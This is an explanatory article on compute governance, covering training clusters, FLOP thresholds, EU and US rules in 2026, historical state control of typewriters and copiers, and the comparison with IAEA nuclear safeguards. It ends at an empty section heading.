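# Regulating the Computing Power Behind Frontier AI Without Authoritarian Control of Computers

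## Large training clusters and how governments can regulate them

Compute governance is the use of public rules about computing hardware to influence how companies and states develop artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the computing power that trains or runs an AI system, and by extension the hardware that supplies it. The most capable AI models are trained on very large collections of specialised chips. A government can find those collections, count the chips in them and, if the law allows it, decide who may use them. Supporters want such rules to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Critics fear that a state with this power over the largest computers would extend it to smaller ones.

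### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers sell these chips mainly for data centres. The processors in phones and laptops are different products, though they can run small AI models. A training cluster is a set of AI chips, usually thousands, with connections fast enough for them to work on one model together. During a training run, the cluster processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training the largest models takes months. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training.

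The largest clusters now use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that could power about 470,000 chips. Belfield (2024) projected in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a single training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts and tens of millions of chips.

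Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The total for a run is a product of four quantities:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice, since chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Suppose they reach 40% utilisation and run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

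10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

For comparison, Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which this cluster would get through in six days.

Two thresholds recur in the law, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The cluster in the example passes the first in about three days and the second in about a month. A thousand of the same chips would need nine or ten months to reach 10^25 and almost eight years to reach 10^26. A home computer a tenth as fast as one such chip would need close to 8,000 years to reach 10^25. A rule with a threshold at this level can therefore leave ordinary computers alone, at least as long as training a powerful model takes this much arithmetic in one place. Belfield likewise says that better algorithms, or advances in training one model across many scattered sites, would leave his own proposals "much less motivating".

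### Why governments look to hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early account of why a government might regulate chips rather than data, algorithms or finished models, based on four properties of chips.

Large-scale compute is detectable because a big training run takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because chips are physical objects that a seller or a government can withhold. It is quantifiable because anyone with access to the hardware can count the chips and measure their speed and the bandwidth between them. Its supply chain is also highly concentrated. A handful of companies, at some steps only one, design the chips, build the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and run the factories.

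All four are properties of hardware, which limits their use to a regulator. Once training ends, the product is a file of weights, which people can copy as easily as any other file. Control over chips is therefore strongest before and during training, and afterwards it mostly affects who can run the model at scale. A FLOP count also measures only the size of a computation, not its purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It reached superhuman performance with less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute behind models like GPT-4. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

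Sastry and colleagues distinguish three capacities that these properties give governments. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. A state might estimate this from public information about chip purchases, require reports, or keep a registry of chips. Allocation means influencing which systems get built, by whom and how soon. A government can give researchers subsidised computing time, and Heim and colleagues also raise the possibility of a large public reserve of compute, which governments could use to speed up or slow down the whole field. Enforcement is the ability to make developers comply with rules, including through technical limits in the hardware.

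The paper has nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how such rules turn out. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this and call the resulting suspicion healthy. They add that not all of them endorse every mechanism the paper explores, and that many of the mechanisms have had only a cursory look.

### From reports to controls inside chips

The available instruments differ mainly in how much of the decision they move from the company to the state.

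Reporting requirements shift the least control to the government. A developer tells the government when it plans a training run above a compute threshold, or shares the results of its safety tests. Belfield expects these requirements to grow. Instead of only giving notice of a run, developers could have to submit a structured argument that it is acceptably safe, which outside assessors would review.

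A developer can rent chips from a cloud company instead of owning them, and a customer who intends to break the rules is unlikely to file a report. Know-your-customer rules address this by requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify their account holders. Heim and colleagues argue that such a rule would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers if it covered only direct purchasers of large capacity. Cloud companies could apply it using information they already have, such as the type of chip, the hours of use and how the chips are networked.

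Audits test whether the reports are true. Belfield describes anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and a technical spot check, in which the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips picked at random. A chip busy with an undeclared training run may fail to answer in time. The auditor learns that the chip may be in use, but nothing about what it is computing. Inspectors could also visit in person to look for tampering and compare the hardware with the reports.

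A licensing rule requires a company to wait for the government's approval, whereas a reporting rule lets it proceed once it has notified the government. Belfield compares licensing with the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. He imagines a second approval at release, when a regulator could demand more tests or further training before the public gets access. He also suggests that governments let companies accumulate advanced chips only if they comply with the whole scheme. A company that could lose its chips over a missing report would, in practice, be working under a licence, even if the law described the rule as a reporting requirement.

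A cap is a limit that no developer can get permission to exceed. It can be a legal limit on the FLOP in a training run, or a physical one. Sastry and colleagues consider chips that could form fast connections with only a few others, which would make them hard to assemble into a large cluster. Heim and colleagues thought such chips could be built, though nobody had done so when they wrote.

The last group of instruments builds rules into the chip itself. A chip might report its location, block certain work or shut down on remote command. In the multiparty version, several parties hold parts of a cryptographic key, and a training run above a certain size can start only if enough of them agree. Heim and colleagues call this speculative and cite as a precedent the nuclear weapon locks that require more than one authorised person. Private contracts are already starting to include a modest form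 of location checking. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

Reports, customer checks and audits give a government information, but it needs some further power to act on what it learns. Licences, caps and chip controls can stop a training run by themselves, so it matters which kind of measure current law provides.

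### The law in late 2026

The European Union has the most developed binding rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* as of 27 July 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold based on other criteria. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the threshold.

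Because companies keep training larger models, the fixed threshold covers more of them every year without any vote in a parliament. In March 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) counted three or four existing systems above it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Experts and EU governments had by then urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

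Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The summer's amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a different category, but left the Commission's power to fine in place (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 20 November 2026).

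The Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, within a month of gaining its new powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered the security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

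The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* includes no express power for the Commission to stop a training run. The Commission may request that a provider take steps to comply with the Act, reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The last three are the strongest measures, but they concern the market, so a company could go on training a model that it has withdrawn from sale in Europe. A request to reduce a risk might conceivably affect training that is still going on.

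States have moved first on AI regulation in the United States, which had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that first appeared in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. Both laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither lets an official halt a training run. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the main attempts were an executive order, a policy framework and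 a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

Bills now before Congress would go much further. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, also starts at 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of it concerns incident reports, audits and safety assessments, but one provision would create an express power to stop training. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend a company's development or internal use of a frontier model on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. The Democratic sponsor was still rewriting the bill at the end of November, and her Republican co-author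 had not signed on to the changes. A separate Senate and House proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

In the meantime, the federal government has a voluntary agreement, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Companies agree to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of the arrangement. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord*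 adds that it establishes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing. The company still decides whether to stop a training run if an auditor finds something alarming partway through.

None of these European or American measures in force expressly authorizes regulators to stop a training run. They require companies to provide information and, in the EU's case, regulate access to the market.

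### A few hundred buildings or every computer

Defenders of compute governance expect regulators to supervise perhaps a few hundred buildings and leave personal computers alone. Belfield expects the rules to concern five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exclude small-scale and non-AI computing. But the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. Opponents argue that a government trying to prevent dangerous capabilities will therefore have to keep lowering its threshold until the rules reach small firms, universities and finally personal computers, and by then the registries and chip controls will already be in place. Heim and colleagues answer that the most capable models will probably still come from a few very large developers as long as extra compute keeps improving performance. That answer works if the aim is to monitor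 the most advanced models, but much less well if the aim is to permanently prevent anyone from having a particular capability. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that governments could use control over compute to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that "some things are better ungoverned".

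## What would make control of computing hardware totalitarian

Opponents of compute governance often call it totalitarian, while its defenders describe it as ordinary regulation of a dangerous industry. Political scientists have given "totalitarian" a fairly exact meaning, and several dictatorships have controlled typewriters, photocopiers and computers closely enough to show what such control involves in practice.

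### Regimes, authoritarian and totalitarian

The word "regime" is neutral in the study of international relations, though in everyday English it often implies disapproval of a government. Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, defined a regime in 1982 as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which expectations converge in a given field. In this sense, a compute governance regime is a body of public rules, institutions and procedures that regulates specified large-scale uses of AI chips. Its principle might be that very large training runs can endanger people who have no say in them, and its norm might be that developers should notify the public of such runs. The 10^26 FLOP threshold would be one of its rules, and a procedure would determine who may change it.

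Krasner argued that new rules or procedures change a regime from within, while new principles or norms replace it with a different one. This distinction helps in judging the fear that compute thresholds will keep falling. A government that lowers its threshold to 10^25 FLOP to keep track of the same few developers still has the same regime. If it lowers the threshold because it has decided that nobody may have a certain capability, it has adopted a new norm, which parliament did not agree to when it voted for the old one.

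"Totalitarian" is a much stronger word than "authoritarian". Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), listed six traits that they expected to find together: an official ideology covering all of life, a single mass party usually under one leader, terror by a secret police, a near-monopoly of mass communication, a near-monopoly of weapons, and central direction of the economy. Most governments keep heavy weapons to themselves, so one trait alone is weak evidence of totalitarianism. Hannah Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), focused more on what such governments were trying to do. She argued that a tyrant destroys people's political life but may leave their private life alone, whereas a totalitarian government uses ideology and terror to destroy both.

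In 1964, the Spanish political scientist Juan Linz classified Franco's Spain as authoritarian. It was plainly not a democracy, but it did not fit these descriptions either. The church, the army and business kept some independence as long as they did not contest Franco's power. The government had no elaborate ideology, seldom mobilised the population, and ruled within vague but fairly predictable limits.

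Authoritarian rule operates without effective political competition or legal restraint, but it may leave much of private life alone. Totalitarian control recognises no protected private sphere or independent check, and it serves to direct society as a whole. Compute governance could lead to either. A president who could give the country's fifty largest training clusters to loyal companies and deny them to everyone else would hold an authoritarian power, even if officials never inspected anyone's personal computer. Defenders who promise to regulate only a few hundred buildings therefore answer the totalitarian charge but not the authoritarian one. That charge becomes more serious if the AI in those buildings turns out to be as powerful as they expect.

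### Typewriters, photocopiers and operating systems

Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu is the clearest case. A decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Its stated purpose was to stop people from typing anti-Communist leaflets.

Romania's *Rules for Registration of Typewriters, Copiers* (1983), an interior ministry regulation published in the official gazette, Buletinul Oficial, mostly concerned state enterprises and other organisations. They had 90 days to register every typewriter, including broken and historical ones, with the militia, as the police were then called. Each year they had to type out every letter, figure and symbol on each machine and keep the sheets for five years, normally in the office for secret documents. They had five days to report that a typewriter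 had moved and 24 hours to report a loss. When a machine wore out, a militia officer took away the arms that carried the letters. A private person needed a written certificate from the militia to buy a typewriter.

Accounts differ in the details of what Romania required of private typewriter owners. *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (Associated Press, 2014) reports that they registered every year and had to explain why they needed a typewriter. A 1986 description of Romanian life, published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, also mentions yearly inspections at the police station to show that nobody had tampered with the keys. A caption from a Romanian museum of the victims of communism, in Sighet Memorial's *Typewriters*, describes visits twice a year and says the police compared the imprints with clandestine manifestos. These checks let the police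 work out which machine had produced any page they obtained, and so whom to question, but did not show them what people typed.

An earlier Romanian decree, from July 1950, required owners to register typewriters and duplicating machines. CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950) reports that the authorities expected to follow registration with confiscation from people they did not trust. The agency marked the report as unevaluated, so it is weak evidence of what the government intended. But opponents of chip registries fear the sequence it describes, in which a government registers owners and then confiscates machines from some of them.

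Underground writing never became as common in Romania as in other communist countries. Radio Romania International's *The underground press in communist Romania* attributes this to the country's unusually repressive political police. Typewriter registration was one of their tools, but it is hard to say how much registration alone suppressed underground writing.

In the Soviet Union, offices and shops had to give the KGB a type sample from every typewriter. Mikoyan (2001), in *Eroding the Soviet “Culture of Secrecy”*, recalls a case at the Moscow institute where he later worked. The KGB traced an illegal social-democratic journal to a typewriter belonging to the director's secretary, who had lent it to her son-in-law. The group behind it had made only a few dozen copies. Five or six young people went to jail for a year, and the secretary lost her job.

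Photocopiers worried the KGB more because they were much faster. Mikoyan edited an academic magazine, and to copy an article he needed the signature of his institute's director or deputy director. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* gives a visitor's account of a Soviet newspaper that kept six copiers in a back office. An official looked over the material before signing the permission slips. Siddiqi (2023) found in *The materiality of secrets* that, from the late 1970s, the secrecy offices inside Soviet workplaces also covered copiers before national holidays and sealed the covers so that any sheet coming out would break the seal. When desktop computers arrived in the 1980s, these offices kept sealing the copiers and printers but for a while ignored the computers, which used no paper.

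People often got round the Soviet rules on copying. The newspaper's visitor sometimes managed it with a smile, and staff got into the locked room after hours. openDemocracy's *Samizdat in Samara* describes photocopied books of 500 or 600 pages that readers borrowed for a day or two. When Mikoyan's director forbade unauthorised copying, the bribes went up. But the KGB could still pick out and jail the people it was concerned about, so the possibility that officials would be too disorganised to abuse chip controls is little reassurance.

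Hungary's controls were milder. According to the Hungarian news magazine HVG, a 1984 ministerial directive put photocopiers under the same rules as printing presses. Company directors had to ensure the machines' "controlled and auditable use", and the police could check. A modern rule for data centres might be worded almost identically. In one year of the same decade, the financier George Soros's programme added 120 copiers to the country's stock.

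In December 2001, Cuba's Ministry of Internal Trade banned the sale of computers, printers and copying equipment to private individuals and associations unless it gave special permission. Raúl Castro's government let shops sell computers to the public in 2008, but one cost several years' average wages. Restricting ownership gives the state very little information about what people write, because most people have no computer to write on.

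North Korea's state-built operating system, Red Star, gives the authorities much more information. Two German security researchers, Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess, analysed version 3 and presented their findings at a hacker conference in December 2015. The system adds a hidden mark, based on the hard disk's serial number, to documents, pictures and videos. Each further computer that handles the file can add its own mark, so anyone who seizes a forbidden film can work out whose machines it passed through. Another component searches for banned files and can delete them. This design extends Romania's method from the page to every copy of a file, without requiring the user to go to a police station. Nobody outside the country knows how many people use the system.

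### Strict rules in democracies

Democracies also register dangerous objects, inspect them and refuse permission to have them. In the United States, buying commercial explosives requires a federal licence or permit. Officials check the applicant's background and may enter the storage site during business hours to compare the stock with the records. An ordinary user's permit lasts three years. A rejected applicant can demand a hearing and then go to a federal court of appeals.

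Aircraft are watched even more closely. Each one has a registration number, and in most busy airspace it must continuously broadcast its identity and position. Hobbyists pick up these broadcasts and publish them. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's certificate, but the pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, and then to a court.

An American explosives store and a Romanian typing office must both keep serial numbers or stock lists, report losses quickly, and admit inspectors. But the explosives rules apply to people who choose to handle something that can kill their neighbours, and inspectors check how much there is and whether any has been stolen. The only real use of a type sample from a typewriter is to find out who wrote something, which does nothing to prevent accidents.

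Computers may fall into both categories. A training cluster can plausibly be classed with explosives, if its critics are right about the danger, while people use a laptop as a typewriter, a photocopier and a private archive.

### Six tests for a control on hardware

*Reach* is the range of people and machines a control covers. Romania's rules covered even typewriters that no longer worked, while explosives permits apply only to people who handle explosives. The reach of a compute control depends mainly on whether its legal definition excludes personal computers and small clusters, and whether it will still exclude them once a small cluster can do what only a large one can do today.

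The test of *knowledge* is what officials learn. They may learn that a machine exists, who has it, how heavily it is being used, or what its owner is doing with it. The Soviet newspaper's copying permits fell into the last category, because someone read the pages before they were copied. The information a government collects is often better evidence of what it wants than the purpose it announces for a rule.

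*Command* is the power officials have to make people do something or stop them from doing it. A duty to notify gives officials little command, and a permit requirement gives them more. A seal or a remote switch can make disobedience physically difficult. Cuba combined a great deal of command with little knowledge, so a control that protects privacy may still be oppressive.

*Legal restraint* means that published rules bind the officials and that an independent court can overrule them. The Soviet censorship agency's list of forbidden information was secret and ran to 183 pages in 1987. Siddiqi notes that people who could not see the list tended to assume that even more was forbidden. Editors had a legal right to appeal against the censors, but Mikoyan knew of nobody who had dared to use it. The right offered little protection because appeals went to the party's propaganda department, which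 the censors answered to.

The *division of power* depends on whether separate bodies write the rule, apply it and review it. Romania's militia approved typewriter buyers, kept the register and received reports of losses, and the police also hunted for whoever wrote leaflets. The Soviet workplace secrecy offices answered to the director and worked under KGB guidance. Splitting a power between two offices does not help much if the same person can give orders to both. The same objection applied to the American plan for the Clipper chip in the 1990s, which divided copies of encryption keys between two executive-branch agencies.

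*Expiry* is whether a power lapses unless a legislature renews it. Soviet workplaces followed the secrecy instructions of 1948 for four decades, and Siddiqi found that a non-disclosure form from 1985 hardly differed from the original. He also describes how a rocket institute lost two copies of a report in 1954. A commission established that the report contained nothing secret, but the search went on through the autumn because the cover had a secrecy stamp. Officials could likewise keep enforcing a compute threshold after it no longer corresponds to any danger.

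Heim and colleagues propose some similar safeguards from the regulators' side. They recommend limits on the types of control a government may use, the information it may request and the entities it may regulate. They also recommend opportunities for judicial review, public reports, protection for whistleblowers, and inspectors general and consumer advocates within the regulator. The periodic reviews they propose are weaker than expiry, since a government can review a power every year and always keep it. Inspectors inside an agency are also a weaker check than a court or parliamentary committee outside it.

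### Why one test is not enough

Even a narrow law that collects little information can become a tool of political control if nobody can challenge its enforcement. Suppose a country regulates only its twelve training clusters of more than 50,000 AI chips. The law doesn't mention personal computers, and inspectors learn only how many chips each building holds. But the political police enforce it, and they can close a cluster without giving reasons or facing a court challenge. They could fail a company's inspection because it let an opposition newspaper use its models. Other companies would see the risk and might turn away such customers without the police having to close another cluster.

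A country could require every computer buyer to register the machine's serial number, as car owners register their cars, so that stolen machines can be returned and faulty batteries recalled. Nobody would need permission to buy a computer, the police would need a court order to consult the register, and the law would lapse after five years. This law would fail the test of reach as badly as Romania's decree did, but it would be a minor nuisance for most people, and it would be wrong to call it totalitarian.

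It would still carry some risk, because a later government that abolished the court order and the five-year limit would have a complete list of the country's computers and their owners. Wide reach makes the other protections more important, since their failure would do more harm.

Control of computing hardware is totalitarian when officials can reach nearly everyone's machines, see what people do with them and decide what they may do, and no court or rival institution can stop them. Control that lacks legal restraint and division of power is authoritarian even if it covers only twelve buildings. Whether a control expires has less bearing on either label, because expiry mostly affects how long a society has to live with a mistake. The American explosives law has no end date, and few people consider it tyrannical, but an emergency power over a fast-changing technology is much more likely to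 need one.

### Do compute limits need a surveillance state?

In online discussions of AI risk, some people assume that regulating computing power would require totalitarian control of hardware, since the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. The extreme version of this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of constant worldwide surveillance meant to stop any individual from causing a catastrophe.

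Others reply that limits on compute would be no more totalitarian than controls on making nuclear weapons. One proponent argues that home computers have been good enough for most everyday purposes for years and don't need to get faster. Under this proposal, the state would monitor GPUs, the graphics processors from which AI chips developed. To prevent hidden stockpiles, every GPU would need a new unlocking code at regular intervals, and the authorities would keep the several secret keys for issuing codes in separate places. The proponent also argues that a secret chip factory would be much harder to run than a secret data centre, but concedes that the policy is too burdensome to justify to anyone who doesn't already expect a catastrophe. The policy would be easier to carry out if each further step towards human-level AI took around 10^27 FLOP.

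Under this scheme, an authority can issue codes without learning what a chip is computing. The scheme's reach is a bigger problem. Gaming computers also contain GPUs, so a rule for all GPUs would extend into millions of homes unless the law covered only data-centre models. The authority could also disable any covered machine by withholding its next code. The separate keys are meant to prevent theft, and they would divide power only if the people holding them were independent of each other and of the government, which the proposal does not require.

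Another participant in these discussions would consider banning computers altogether. Officials would only have to find chip factories and data centres and order them to close, backed by the force of a democratic state. States would also lose the computers they use for surveillance. A ban may need less information than a permit system, since nobody has to tell good uses from bad ones. But few people would think it increased liberty, because it would take from everyone the tool that Cuba withheld from its citizens.

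Other people worry less about AI escaping human control than about governments or a few companies keeping firm control of it. They see restrictions on freely available models as a step towards that outcome. A surveillance state is only part of their concern, because even a narrow regime that worked perfectly could leave a handful of officials and executives in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

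Much of the disagreement over surveillance is about how much computing power dangerous AI systems will need in the future. If a good home computer will eventually be enough, a permanent ban on such systems will fail the test of reach however it is worded, and enforcing it will probably require knowing what people do at home. The comparison with nuclear regulation works only if dangerous systems continue to need large clusters, because enriching uranium takes equipment that people don't have at home.

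## How nuclear material is governed and how far the comparison holds

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that countries do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into bombs. Its inspectors visit reactors and fuel plants across most of the world but do not inspect ordinary homes. Supporters of compute governance often take the agency as a model for overseeing AI training. Whether it is a good model depends on how closely chips resemble uranium. It also depends on how much nuclear control has restricted liberty, because national governments went much further than the IAEA.

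### How safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. They must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures used to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the standard terms.

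A country first declares all its nuclear material and describes the plants that hold it. The full procedures apply once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they don't cover mines. A country can ask the agency to exempt small amounts, such as up to ten tonnes of natural uranium or the few grams inside a measuring instrument.

Accounting comes next. Operators record everything that enters or leaves each area of a plant, and from time to time they measure what is actually there. The difference between the books and the measurement is the "material unaccounted for":

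unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. The books show 510 kg. If the staff find only 508 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. A thief may have taken it, or the scales may be slightly off.

To judge how serious a gap is, inspectors use the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses along the way. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For uranium, it counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, and 75 kg in less enriched uranium. The missing 2 kg in the example would be a quarter of a significant quantity. But a plant that handles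 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of half a percent, could be wrong by 40 kg, or five significant quantities, so accounting alone cannot rule out a diversion there.

The agency also estimates how quickly a country could turn each material into bomb parts. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for less enriched uranium. Inspectors need to check materials with shorter times more often.

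During an inspection, inspectors compare the operator's records with the country's reports, count items, take samples and make their own measurements. Between inspections, they rely on seals and cameras. If they sealed a store after measuring it and the seal is still intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure everything again.

If the agency cannot verify that all the material is still in peaceful use, its 35-country Board of Governors can report the country to the UN Security Council. The Board does not need proof that anyone has built a bomb, but it must give the country a reasonable chance to explain itself. The agency cannot punish anyone. The Board reported North Korea in 1993. The country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

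These procedures were designed to check declared material, and in Iraq they missed a secret enrichment programme. Inspectors discovered it after the Gulf War of 1991, part of it at a research centre that the IAEA had been visiting for years. The agency responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Countries that accept it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make parts for centrifuges, and some research that uses no nuclear material. They must describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit places with no declared material and take samples of soil, water or dust.

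Nuclear safeguards expanded, much as critics fear compute rules would. They first covered particular reactors and shipments, then all of a country's nuclear material, and later research and manufacturing. But each country had to agree to the expansion. At the end of 2025, the Additional Protocol, which extended safeguards to research and manufacturing, was in force in 144 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Another twelve states had signed it but not brought it into force, including Iran, which signed in 2003. A national regulator with the power to lower its own compute threshold could expand its rules without anyone else's agreement.

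### Limits on the inspectors

Many of the safeguards rules protect the countries and companies under inspection. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must protect trade secrets. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on site without taking copies away. A country can also ask for a separate accounting area around a secret industrial process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without seeing the process. Inspectors at a data centre might similarly check how many chips are present and how much power they draw, but not what the chips are computing.

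On routine visits, inspectors can go only to agreed points in a plant. They cannot operate equipment or give orders to the staff. The country may reject individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the rest. Inspection time also has a ceiling, which is 50 person-days a year for a reactor. For plants with plutonium or more enriched uranium, the ceiling generally rises with the square root of the inventory, so four times as much material doubles the ceiling.

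The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more access but also sets limits on it. They must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons, though two hours can be enough if they are already at the site. They must come during working hours and may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". If something looks inconsistent, the country usually gets to explain before the agency asks for access. The country can also request "managed access", in which the two sides agree how to protect commercial secrets or information useful to bomb-makers, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The protocol's definition of nuclear research excludes basic scientific research.

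Of the six tests, this system does well on knowledge and command. Officials learn how much material there is and where, and under the agency's older rules, from 1968, they could not ask a country to stop operating a plant without an explicit decision by the Board. Legal restraint is more complicated, because nearly all the rights in this system belong to governments. A country can object to an inspector or take a dispute to arbitration, but the owner of a laboratory has only the rights that national law provides, which may offer little protection in a dictatorship.

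Nuclear safeguards are also least strict for the countries with the most dangerous technology. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain covered only "selected facilities", under voluntary agreements that allow these countries to withdraw material. Other countries may remove material from safeguards for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine reactors. An AI agreement with the same exemptions would leave out all military training runs, as well as the United States and China, where most of the largest developers are.

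### Matching uranium to chips

Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model to enriching uranium. Both processes are long, expensive and hard to hide, and both depend on an input that few can produce.

| Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|
| Mined and processed uranium | Finished AI chips |
| Enrichment | Training |
| Uranium enriched to a low or high level | Model below or above some level of capability |
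| Centrifuge | Individual AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre |

The comparison treats chips as both the uranium and the centrifuge. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the match is inexact, since chips do the processing and the material they process is data. Nuclear accounting follows the material from plant to plant, but nobody can keep a stock account of data and model weights, because they are files. An AI inspectorate would have to track the machines instead.

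In one respect, chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. A fuel plant handles powders and liquids that no one can measure exactly, but chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so measurement error cannot explain a missing one.

Finding undeclared chips is much harder. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so border guards can detect them with instruments, and inspectors can tell how far uranium has been enriched from a few particles of dust. Chips give off no radiation, and a chip used for three months on a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to forecast the weather. Power consumption and heat may reveal a large data centre, but they give little indication of what it is doing.

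The comparison is weakest for model weights. Designs for nuclear weapons can spread without producing many new nuclear powers, because a design is useless without the material, but public weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the controlled step. Sastry and colleagues take this as a reason for strong cybersecurity and for having rules in place before such models exist. Late detection is also much less useful for weights than for missing plutonium, which inspectors can at least hope to recover. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier reaches 10^26 FLOP in about a month, and by the time an annual audit found the run, copies of the model could be in a dozen countries.

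Finally, apart from improvements in weapon design, 8 kg of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in 2050 as it is today. But a given amount of computing power can produce more capable models as methods improve. If the compute needed for a certain capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now could be matched with 10^25 in a little over three years. A regulator would therefore have to keep revising its "significant quantity" of compute.

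### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

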